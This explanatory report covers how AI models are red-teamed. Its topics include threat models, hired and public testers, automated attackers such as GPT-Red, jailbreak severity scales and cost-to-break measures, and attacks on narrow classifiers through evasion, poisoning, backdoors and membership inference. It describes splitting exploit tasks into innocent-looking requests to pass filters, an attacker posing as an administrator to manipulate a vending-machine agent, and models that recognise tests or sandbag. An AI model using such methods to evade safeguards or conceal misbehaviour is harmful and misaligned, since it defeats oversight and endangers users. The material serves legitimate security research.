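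The list of risks tested can be short for a narrow model, such as the classifier for detecting images of child sexual abuse that OpenAI (2026) released in November. Its model card covers accuracy, performance across demographic groups and known limitations. The card has no sections on weapons, cyberattack or alignment, which would make little sense for such a model. It also has no section on evasion, although people who share these images have a motive to disguise them. A developer might have good reason to keep the results of evasion tests private, because publishing the disguises that work would help offenders.

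The card also has a section on precision, which is the share of flagged images that really are abusive. Precision matters because abusive images are rare among uploads. If one image in 100,000 is abusive, ten million images would include 100 abusive ones. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 90 abusive images and about 10,000 innocent ones, which could lead to thousands of false accusations without human review.

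Even basic figures are uncommon in this field. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write that platforms have relied on a very small number of opaque classifiers to find previously unidentified abuse images. A short list of risks therefore doesn't guarantee that a developer has tested them all or published the results.

The list of risks to test shrinks much less for a derived model. OpenAI's life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind-6, has a narrower purpose than GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still has sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also lists eight biological and chemical tests, including one on how coronaviruses enter cells. The extra training in biology is a reason to test biology more thoroughly while keeping the other tests. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards.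 Wang and colleagues observe that an attacker with full access to a model can usually break its safeguards with a little further training.

The risks of a narrow product depend largely on what it can access. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that can safely create and save a sensitive image and send email, but could do harm by emailing that image to the wrong person. Testing the two tools separately would not reveal this risk.

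| Kind of model | What drops out | What stays | What becomes sharper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow predictive model, such as a tumour classifier | Malware, persuasion, weapons advice, pursuit of its own goals | Evasion, data poisoning, privacy leaks, unequal error rates | Missed cases and false alarms, because staff act on the result |
| Scientific foundation model, such as a DNA model | Harmful conversation, election fraud, instructions hidden in emails | Biological misuse, data poisoning, errors on poorly represented organisms, privacy leaks if the training data include human genomes | Design of dangerous sequences |
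| Derived model, such as a medical assistant | Nothing, until tests show that an ability has gone | The general-purpose list | Errors in its field, such as a wrong dose; safeguards weakened by fine-tuning |
| Narrow product, such as a shop's customer-service bot | Actions for which it has no tools or permissions | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, harmful content, false statements | Leaks of customer data, unauthorised refunds, promises that the shop must honour |

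The risks to test depend on the particular model as well as its kind. For example, a Go program that learned by playing against itself has no patients' records to leak, and a customer-service bot poses no risk of unauthorised refunds if it cannot issue refunds. A general chatbot and a medical assistant can both give a wrong dose, but the medical assistant's error is more dangerous because a nurse has more reason to trust its answer.

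### Catastrophes or common harms first?

Red teams don't have time to test everything thoroughly, so they have to prioritise. Frontier developers attach the strictest rules to catastrophic risks. Anthropic released Fable 5.1's underlying model even though it gave bad responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. But because the model might have reached CB-1, the company applied real-time filters, access controls and a programme that pays people to report jailbreaks. OpenAI tests for mental health risks, but they are not among the three tracked categories whose thresholds can delay a release.

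The argument for testing catastrophic risks first is that nobody can undo a catastrophe. A developer can correct a chatbot's bad diet advice if users complain, but it cannot recall a virus that someone has made with a model's help. It also cannot wait for evidence from real use, because the first clear evidence might be an outbreak.

The case for putting common harms first is that they are already happening and researchers can measure them. They can also go unnoticed without deliberate testing, because a rejected job applicant sees only one rejection, so even a strongly biased model may produce few complaints. Preparing for catastrophes also has drawbacks. For example, Fable 5.1's filters block some harmless requests.

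Multiplying the size of each harm by its probability gives an unreliable ranking when the probability of a rare harm is uncertain. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If the same model has a billion users and gives fatal advice to one in a million of them each year, that toll is 1,000, ten times higher. But if the chance of the attack is 1 in 100, its expected toll is 10,000, ten times that of the bad advice. Researchers can estimate the rate of bad advice from conversations, but they have no comparable record of AI-assisted mass attacks from which to estimate the chance of one.

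A red team also needs to know how much harm another week of testing would prevent. If a company has spent months testing for risks related to biological weapons and only a few days on eating disorders, another week on eating disorders may prevent more harm, even if biological weapons are the greater danger overall.

Wang and colleagues, who work at the company Scale AI, fully agree with neither side of this dispute. They want researchers to test products against clear safety rules and realistic attackers before they turn to "abstract social biases or ethical principles". They reason that people disagree about what counts as harmful, and that the answer depends on the product. A tool for novelists may need to describe a murder, while a maths tutor for children does not. They also worry about chatbots that reinforce a vulnerable user's distorted beliefs, so they are not arguing for testing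 catastrophic risks alone.

Their objection is strongest against bias tests that aren't tied to a particular use, and much weaker for a tool that screens job applicants. The employer can require the tool to treat equally qualified men and women alike, and a tester can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. By the researchers' own standard, bias would then belong near the top of the list.

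The dispute also matters less for some specialised models than for general ones. A tumour classifier has almost no potential to cause a catastrophe, so its testers can concentrate on missed cancers and on who is harmed by its errors. Testers of a DNA model should spend most of their effort on the risk that someone will use it to design a dangerous virus.

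## How are general-purpose frontier models red-teamed?

After deciding which risks to test, a developer designs an exercise for each one. The team chooses a threat model and a version of the AI model, attacks that version, grades the results, fixes what it can and tests again. The attackers may be hired experts, members of the public or other AI models, and the largest developers use all three.

### Choosing the threat model and the version

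For an AI agent, the threat model has to state exactly what an attacker can reach. OpenAI has trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, and the *GPT-Red* paper (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules it works under. GPT-Red may alter one piece of outside material, such as a web page the target looks up, or a few minor files. It may not alter files that hold the user's standing instructions. It usually sees the user's latest message, and it has a limited number of attempts against the target. Without such rules, GPT-Red could succeed by changing things that no real outsider could reach, and OpenAI would be training its models to resist impossible attacks.

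When the user is the attacker, the threat model needs a line between permitted and forbidden help. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning systems that are open to the public.
- **Benign use**, such as fixing a flaw that somebody has already identified.

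The filters on Claude Fable 5 aim to block everything in the first two groups. They also block many low-risk requests as a safety margin, so a tester who gets one of these past the filters has found a gap in the margin but has not obtained anything very dangerous.

Which version of a model a team tests depends on what it wants to know. To measure cyber ability, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off. In one test, the model succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts to write exploits for flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so the result does not mean that the model could take over a Firefox user's computer. It does show that preventing misuse depends heavily on the safeguards, which testers examine by attacking Fable 5.1.

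Even with its filters turned off, a model may refuse requests because of its training, so testers may not see everything it can do. For some biology tests, Anthropic therefore used a "helpful-only" version, which has no training against harmful behaviour. The company gives outside evaluators a version with that training, one without it, or both.

A single setting can change the result. Gray Swan discovered that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" for earlier system cards had let the models reason before answering, because a default had changed. In the corrected results for one set of computer-use tests, attackers succeeded in 0.18% of attempts on Claude Opus 5 when it reasoned first and 3.57% when it did not.

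### Human experts

Outside experts can find problems that the developer had not thought to test for. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports that testers of GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. Checking only the words of its replies would have missed this. OpenAI also asks outsiders to look for ways around its existing safeguards.

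Anthropic hired two companies to red-team Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Each task required a working exploit for a publicly documented flaw, inside an isolated test environment. The testers never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak, but they reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks.

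Reviewers then read the transcripts. In one of the 11 cases, the model had found and patched a flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other 10, the testers had divided the job into requests that were each defensive or educational. The model never saw the target or the overall aim, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim. Six of these sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only because a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Each success was specific to its task and took a lot of manual work.

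The other company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts, some by hand and some automatically, but got no output that an attacker could turn into a weapon.

Anthropic's conclusion that the safeguards held depends partly on its policy. If the policy had banned the harmless-looking pieces, the same transcripts would have contained 10 breaks. The policy has a good reason for allowing them, since a ban would also have stopped programmers from getting ordinary help, but that reason doesn't establish how much Fable 5.1 contributed to the four exploits. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided. Running the second model alone on the same tasks would test that expectation.

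### How serious is a jailbreak?

A count of breaks treats a trivial one and a disastrous one alike. Anthropic has therefore drafted a severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on.
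- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if the scores seem to understate the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak stays at level 0.

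Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it at the time, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

This example shows a limit of Trajectory Labs' tests, one of which used Log4Shell. Testers can use publicly documented flaws to check whether an exploit works without creating a new danger, but an attacker gains little from an exploit for a well-known flaw. Such a test therefore shows whether a technique gets past the safeguards, but it leaves uncertain how much capability an attacker could gain. On Anthropic's scale, the four successes would probably also score low for breadth and ease of weaponisation.

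### Public contests and bounties

Hired teams are small, so developers also let the public attack their models. Gray Swan has run 19 public contests since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. In November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke them 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8% per message. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

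The contestants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each, yet nearly three-quarters never broke a model. Some probably gave up after a few messages, but skill also seems to matter a great deal, since the 1,179 people who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each. The success rate per message is therefore a poor estimate of what one determined expert could do, but it is more useful for comparing models attacked by the same contestants.

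Frontier models have become much harder to break. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in 2024 contestants broke some open Chinese models within minutes, and clever contestants could usually break models from OpenAI and Anthropic within about a day. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a Melbourne lawyer. Contests now involve agents as well as chatbots, which takes more technical skill, so fewer people can compete. A prompt-injection contest that began in October 2026 offered $300,000 in prizes, and its sponsors included Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

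Attacks from contests can be reused as a benchmark. Gray Swan selected 1,804 that worked on many different models and now tests new models with them. The comparison can be unfair to models that were targets in the contests, because people designed some of the attacks to exploit those models' particular weaknesses. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not contest targets.

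In a bounty programme, a company offers to pay people who report jailbreaks. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a programme in which outsiders spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, SecurityWeek reports. It later opened another for cyber jailbreaks in the released model. Bounties attract people the company would not have thought to hire, but they cannot ensure that anyone examines a particular risk.

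### The attacker, the target and the judge

In automated red-teaming, usually an attacker model writes an attack, a target model responds, and a judge decides whether the attack worked. The attacker can then use the verdict to improve its next attempt.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train an attacker this way. The method starts with a goal in plain English, such as getting a model to write malware. A large language model turns the goal into specific examples, suggests ways to disguise the request and writes a marking guide for the judge. The attacker, a small model (Qwen3-8B), then trains on more than 36,000 prompts built from these materials.

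The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a reward makes successful behaviour more likely. Output without a readable attack earns a low reward, a readable attack that fails earns slightly more, and one that succeeds earns a high reward. The middle reward lets the attacker learn before its attacks start to work.

The attacker improved even at goals it had not been trained on. The researchers measured success on these goals with separate detection software that had not been used in the attacker's training. This matters because an attacker can learn to score well with its judge without learning to cause the behaviour the judge is supposed to detect.

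### How GPT-Red learns

An attacker that trains against one fixed target may learn only that target's quirks. A target that trains against a fixed set of attacks may likewise learn to resist only those. Self-play addresses both problems by training the attacker and the defenders together, so that each has to adapt to the other's progress. In each round of GPT-Red's training:

1. The system picks a task, such as summarising emails, and a defender to carry it out.
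2. It picks a place for the attack, such as the body of one email, and a goal, such as stealing a password.
3. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender, studies the results and submits its best one.
4. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules of the threat model.
5. The defender meets the attack in the course of its task and carries on from there.
6. The system scores both sides and adjusts both models to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

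The rewards vary from task to task, but for prompt injection the two objectives have roughly this form:

Attacker: maximise E[*v* × *s*]

Defender: maximise E[(1 − *s*) × *t*]

E stands for the average over many rounds. *v* is 1 if the attack obeys the rules, *s* is 1 if it achieves its goal, and *t* is 1 if the defender completes the user's task; each is otherwise 0. If a valid attack works, GPT-Red gets 1 and the defender gets 0. If the defender ignores the attack and finishes the task, the defender gets 1 and GPT-Red gets 0. If it ignores the attack but doesn't finish the task, both get 0. Without *t*, an email assistant could get a perfect score by refusing to open any email.

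For jailbreaks, the yes-or-no *s* is replaced by a score for how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. GPT-Red tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it. The checks reject attacks in which the prompt already contains the forbidden material and the defender only has to make a superficial change, such as translating it, because the user would learn nothing new from the answer.

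Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow set of tricks. In a trial with nine defenders, attacks that beat one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. The final attacker trained against a range of OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, using about as much computation as the company uses for the same stage of training a main product.

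### Did GPT-Red beat people?

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI recreated scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, while the human contestants did so in 13%, according to OpenAI's project announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

Part of this gap comes from practice against the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without testing it. Its success rate rose considerably once it could test attacks on GPT-5.1 and revise them. GPT-Red could also test and revise its attacks, and it did better still, so its training helped too. The 84% therefore reflects both training and practice. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never produce.

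GPT-Red has also successfully attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, taking orders over a messaging app and setting prices. GPT-Red practised on a copy, then attacked the real agent by posing as a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards are being tested.

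The system has had less training on attacks that use images, attacks spread over long conversations, and jailbreaks. The 84% figure is for prompt injection and may not hold when a user seeks help with a weapon.

### Attackers with a fixed budget

Anthropic's automated attacker focuses on cyber misuse. A helpful-only model plays a human red-teamer and can query the target up to 400 times. It finds out when a safeguard has blocked it and can rewind the conversation to try something else. Each task has a goal, such as encrypting a victim's files in an isolated environment, and a program checks whether the attacker has achieved it. Anthropic runs the evaluation eight times for each model. It found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

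The limit of 400 makes the comparison meaningful, since almost any success rate will rise if the attacker can keep trying. Success also depends on whether the attacker can adapt. SC Media reports that Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task in tests that made no specific attempt to evade them. This shows that the filters detect plain requests for help with an attack, which is necessary but much easier than stopping someone who changes the request after each refusal.

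Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards with Shade, its automated attacker. In one test, Shade tried to get useful answers to 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use ones, and succeeded with two of the dual-use queries. In another, Shade worked with 24 pieces of code that contained known flaws. Fable 5.1 identified flaws and sometimes wrote inputs to demonstrate them, which the policy permits, but it produced no working exploit.

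These results are far better than those for prompt injection in coding environments, where a stronger version of Shade succeeded more than half the time. But the cyber filters are meant to detect dangerous requests from the user, whereas in a prompt injection the user's request is innocent, so a strong result on one threat is weak evidence about the other.

### What does it cost to break a model?

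FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, measures models' robustness in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the group broke known jailbreaks into their basic components and built software that recombines them into a vast range of new attacks. It reports results from several hundred thousand prompts on four leading models, all tested under the same conditions.

The group calls an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or cyberattacks. A model's score is the estimated cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's software.

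| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for an attack that worked in every field tested; $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; likely more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; likely more than $14,000 |

A simple model relates such a cost to an attack success rate. Suppose trying one candidate attack costs *c* dollars and a share *p* of candidates are universal jailbreaks. An attacker who picks candidates at random will spend *c*/*p* dollars on average to find one. If a trial costs 10 cents and one candidate in 500 is a universal jailbreak, the average is $50.

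If *n* candidates all fail, the rule of three puts *p* below about 3/*n*, so the average cost is probably at least *cn*/3. For 300,000 failures at 10 cents each, that is $10,000. Under this model, the lower limit for a strong defence depends partly on how long the testers searched. A figure such as "more than $14,000" is therefore weaker evidence than the $58 for Grok 4.5, which comes from successful attacks.

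Cost-to-break has an advantage over attack success rate because it accounts for the cost of trying again. A one in 1,000 chance of a successful attack offers little protection if each attempt costs a cent. The measure also makes models easy to compare, which matters because an attacker who fails with one can move to another. Some of the components that worked against the weaker models came from public forums.

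The main drawback is that the figures assume a low-effort attacker using one set of tools. For some models, FAR.AI found that an expert who learned from earlier results could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The group also held back some attacks. Because the definition requires success on more than three-quarters of requests, a jailbreak that unlocked a single catastrophic answer would not count. FAR.AI says that a good score does not certify a model as secure.

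### What people and programs find

OpenAI explained in earlier work that automated attackers tended either to repeat known attacks or to produce new ones that did not work. GPT-Red has weakened that criticism. An early version found a new class of prompt injection, in which the attacker's text imitates the target's own reasoning, at about the same time as outside researchers did.

But people still chose GPT-Red's tasks, the places where it could insert an attack and the goals it was rewarded for reaching. An attacker rewarded for stealing passwords is not rewarded for discovering that a model is imitating a user's voice. People remain most valuable for finding this kind of unexpected behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators caught several recent incidents that its internal evaluations had missed, including the Mythos 5.1 sandbox incident.

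Programs are better than human teams at volume and repetition. A developer can run the same automated attacker on every new model to see whether a change has helped. Results from human teams are harder to compare because the teams learn between exercises and their members may change. The two approaches also inform each other. Shade's training includes attacks that people devised for Gray Swan's contests, and a program can turn a class of attack that a person discovers into thousands of test cases.

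### Grading the attacks

A person or an automated system has to decide whether each attack succeeded. When real successes are rare, even a judge with a low error rate may report more false successes than real ones, as with the classifier for abusive images.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested three Anthropic models, including Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful aims. The researchers sent every apparent success to a panel of five AI judges and required at least four to agree.

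If each judge had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a failure as a success, the chance of four or more doing so would be about one in 20 million. Real judges are likely to share some blind spots, so the improvement will be smaller. The panel also can't recover successes that were missed at the start, because it only reviews attempts that were flagged.

Programs that check a concrete outcome, such as whether a file is encrypted, avoid some of these problems because they don't require the judgement needed to decide whether an explanation would help a criminal. Anthropic still needs a separate check on its automated attacker, which might pass the program's test without carrying out the task.

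*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends grading the request separately from the response in cases that require judgement. At Scale AI, graders assess the request before they read the answer, because a harmless answer can make a malicious request look innocent. They then assess how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium-severity finding if the user asked to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target.

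Attackers often divide a job into harmless-looking parts, so Scale's graders score a conversation as a whole. That would catch a tool assembled over several messages, but not everything Trajectory Labs did in the Log4Shell session, where the testers spread some of the parts over separate conversations.

### When refusing is the failure

Refusing legitimate requests is a particular problem in cybersecurity, because most people who ask for help are developers, students and defenders, and attackers can turn to more permissive models. In September 2026, Scale sent 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse to six models. The weakest, an open-weight model, gave harmful help on 44% of them. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

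Oathout and colleagues argue that a frontier model protects nobody by refusing to explain a common security tool, because attackers can get the explanation elsewhere and developers lose useful help. They count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. To detect such failures, they write four requests on the same topic with different levels of risk, and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Their argument is strongest for widely available knowledge and weaker for abilities that only the best models have, since an attacker may be unable to get that help elsewhere.

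In Anthropic's coding tool, without extra safeguards, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of legitimate ones. Opus 5 refused fewer malicious requests (83.6%) but helped with more legitimate ones (99.7%), so ranking the models by refusals alone would be misleading.

### When the model recognises the test

Even when grading is accurate, a model may notice that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and not mention it. To look for signs of this in Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into English descriptions, then compared those descriptions with what the model wrote.

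In one long simulation, the model supported a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and encouraging them to spend time with other people. The conversation never mentioned a test, but the tool's descriptions suggested that the model was treating it as a graded exercise. Evaluation awareness can make a model look worse as well as better. In other cases, the model appeared to believe that a scenario was a fake test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway.

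These examples cannot show how common the problem is, because they came from an early version of the model and mostly from conversations that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning. The tool's descriptions may also be wrong.

A related worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. Anthropic checked 500 transcripts from biology tests and 300 from cyber tests and found no sign of it. However, a model that could hide its reasons for failing might pass a check that relies on reading transcripts, and Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

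A model could also avoid detection by misbehaving very rarely. If it did so in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 4,000 conversations would have only about a 4% chance of catching it, but ten million conversations with users would include about 100 cases.

### Fixing the problem and testing again

In June 2026, a jailbreak report led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw Fable 5, a frontier model it had released on June 9. Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

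The company then tested how much the bypass would have helped an attacker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only the safety margin around the truly dangerous requests. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the model returned the next day.

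The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. By September, Anthropic had loosened the rules for Fable 5.1 so that any user can look for flaws in source code. Some of what the Amazon researchers obtained might therefore no longer count as a break. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report. To learn whether a fix works more widely, a team has to test it against attacks that it did not use to build the fix.

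OpenAI took this approach after training GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red. It used the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks for training and kept the stronger half for testing. It also left all coding-agent tasks out of this training. Across the held-out attacks and tasks, the model's rate of resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. OpenAI reports much better results on familiar attacks, with GPT-5.6 Sol failing against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, the kind that a user types in. The company also checked that the model had not become safer simply by refusing more legitimate requests or losing other abilities.

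The gap between these results suggests that the model learned partly to resist attacks in general and partly to resist GPT-Red's style. An attacker who works differently might do better than 0.05%. OpenAI therefore also tried the human contestants' original attacks, all of which failed. The grader had marked one as a success, but a person who checked the transcript found that this was wrong. Those attacks were old by then, and the contestants had no chance to revise them for the new model. GPT-Red, which could adapt its attacks, still succeeded in just under 4% of attempts in the same scenarios.

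## How are narrow classifiers, detectors and game-playing systems attacked in tests?

Testers of narrow predictive models can usually write down the task, the correct output and the attacker's aim before they start, because a scan either shows a tumour or doesn't, and a Go program either wins or loses. They can then run thousands of attacks automatically and count the successes without a panel of judges, whereas red teams that test chatbots spend much of their effort deciding whether an attack has worked.

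Testers have to decide what an attacker may do. If an attacker may repaint a photograph of a cat until it shows a dog, a classifier that labels it "dog" is correct. Much of the theory in this field concerns where to set such limits.

### Evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), divides attacks on predictive AI into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, all of which can affect a tumour classifier. Poisoning can mean tampering with the model itself as well as its training data, and a privacy attack can aim to find out how the model works.

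Vassilev and colleagues also classify attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker can do little more than send it inputs, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. White-box tests show the worst case, while black-box tests are closer to what most outsiders could do.

Some poisoning attacks make a model worse at everything. For example, researchers trained a spam filter on spam emails filled with words from legitimate ones, and it began to block real mail. Routine accuracy checks usually catch this damage, but they can miss a backdoor, which affects only inputs that contain a chosen trigger, such as a mark in the corner of a scan. Researchers demonstrated a backdoor in 2017 by adding a small patch to some training images and giving those images a false label.

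A red team can plant a backdoor in a test copy of the model and see whether the developer's checks find it. It should try several kinds of trigger, because many defences assume a fixed pattern. Researchers have also used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. Models that keep learning from outside data, or that use public collections of malware or DNA sequences, are especially exposed to poisoned data. Attackers have sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

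Membership inference, the best-known privacy attack, tries to work out whether a particular example, such as a patient's scan, was in the training data. A simple version uses the model's loss, which measures how far the output is from the correct answer and is usually lower for examples the model trained on. For a classifier, the loss is often −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Suppose the average loss on training scans is 0.05, and the attacker uses this as the cutoff. If the model gives the correct label for a patient's scan a probability of 99%, the loss is 0.01, and the attacker guesses that the scan was in the training data. At 80%, the loss is 0.22, and the attacker guesses that it was not.

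Differential privacy, a method that adds randomness during training, limits how much anyone can learn about a single record, but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Testers can check how well it works by adding made-up records to the training data and trying to detect them. Differential privacy does not prevent model extraction, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to build a working copy. With a good copy, the attacker can develop evasion attacks using white-box methods, then try them on the original.

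### The mathematics of evasion

Let *x* be an input, *y* its correct label, *f* the model, *L* the loss and *δ* the attacker's change to the input. An evasion test can look for the smallest change that causes a mistake:

minimise ‖*δ*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*

Or it can set a limit, *ε*, and look for the most damaging change within it:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

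Testers usually measure the size of the change, ‖*δ*‖, with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ₂ norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, found by squaring the change to each pixel, adding the squares and taking the square root.

For a small example, imagine a detector of fake photographs that looks at only three pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It calculates a score and labels the picture a fake if the score is above zero:

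score = 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + *x*₃ − 0.5

A fake with pixels (0.6, 0.2, 0.3) scores 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the detector catches it. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 lowers the score by darkening the first and third pixels, which have positive weights, and brightening the second, which has a negative weight. The new picture, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), scores 1.0 − 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.2 and passes as genuine.

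With a limit of *ε* per pixel, the attacker can lower the score by up to *ε* times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum is 6, so any limit above 0.4/6, or about 0.067, is enough to cross the boundary. Measured by the ℓ₂ norm, the distance to the boundary is 0.4/√(2² + 3² + 1²), or about 0.107.

A change of 0.1 to each pixel might be visible, but larger images need much smaller changes. If an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.02 or −0.02, changing every pixel by 0.01 can move the score by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.02, so a tester who added random noise would be unlikely to find the weakness.

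### From one step to many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that neural networks are close enough to linear for a similar attack to work. In place of the weights, their fast gradient sign method uses the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. The attacker moves every pixel by *ε* in the direction that raises the loss. One network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

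The attack works better than the explanation behind it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. If the loss curves along the way, one large step may miss the best attack, so stronger methods take many small steps and check the direction each time. Projected gradient descent, a standard method of this kind, works as follows:

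1. Start at the original image or a random point close to it.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move each pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel has moved more than *ε* from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2, often dozens of times.

A black-box attacker can't calculate the gradient but can often estimate it. If the model outputs its confidence, the attacker can make small changes to the image and see how the confidence changes. If the model outputs only a label, the attacker can start with an image that it misclassifies and move that image towards the original, keeping only the changes that preserve the mistake. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

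Attackers can also build a substitute model, attack it, and hope the same attack works on the real target. Researchers used a substitute to get past Proofpoint's email protection. In computer security, however, the altered input must remain useful to the attacker. Malware may stop running if a few of its bytes are changed, whereas a photograph with a few changed pixels is still recognisable.

Criminals may not need gradient-based methods to evade a detector. In one study, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as evasion attempts. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. The sample would not have included pages that fooled the detector completely, so it may have missed more sophisticated attacks. The study still gives testers a good reason to try simple methods as well as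 gradient-based ones.

### Measuring robustness

The main defence against evasion is adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues described as two nested problems in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

minimise over the model's parameters: E[ max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over all ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* ]

The inner problem is to find the permitted change to each training example that most increases the model's loss. The outer problem is to adjust the model to minimise its average loss on these altered examples. In practice, developers attack the training images, keep the correct labels and train on the results.

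Such a defence can look strong because the attack used to test it was weak. To reduce this risk, researchers often use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains that AutoAttack has fixed settings and automatically checks that the attacks have run long enough. Three of the attacks use gradients and the fourth needs only the model's output. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when AutoAttack's creators retested more than 50 defended models, the original robustness figures were often too high by more than ten percentage points.

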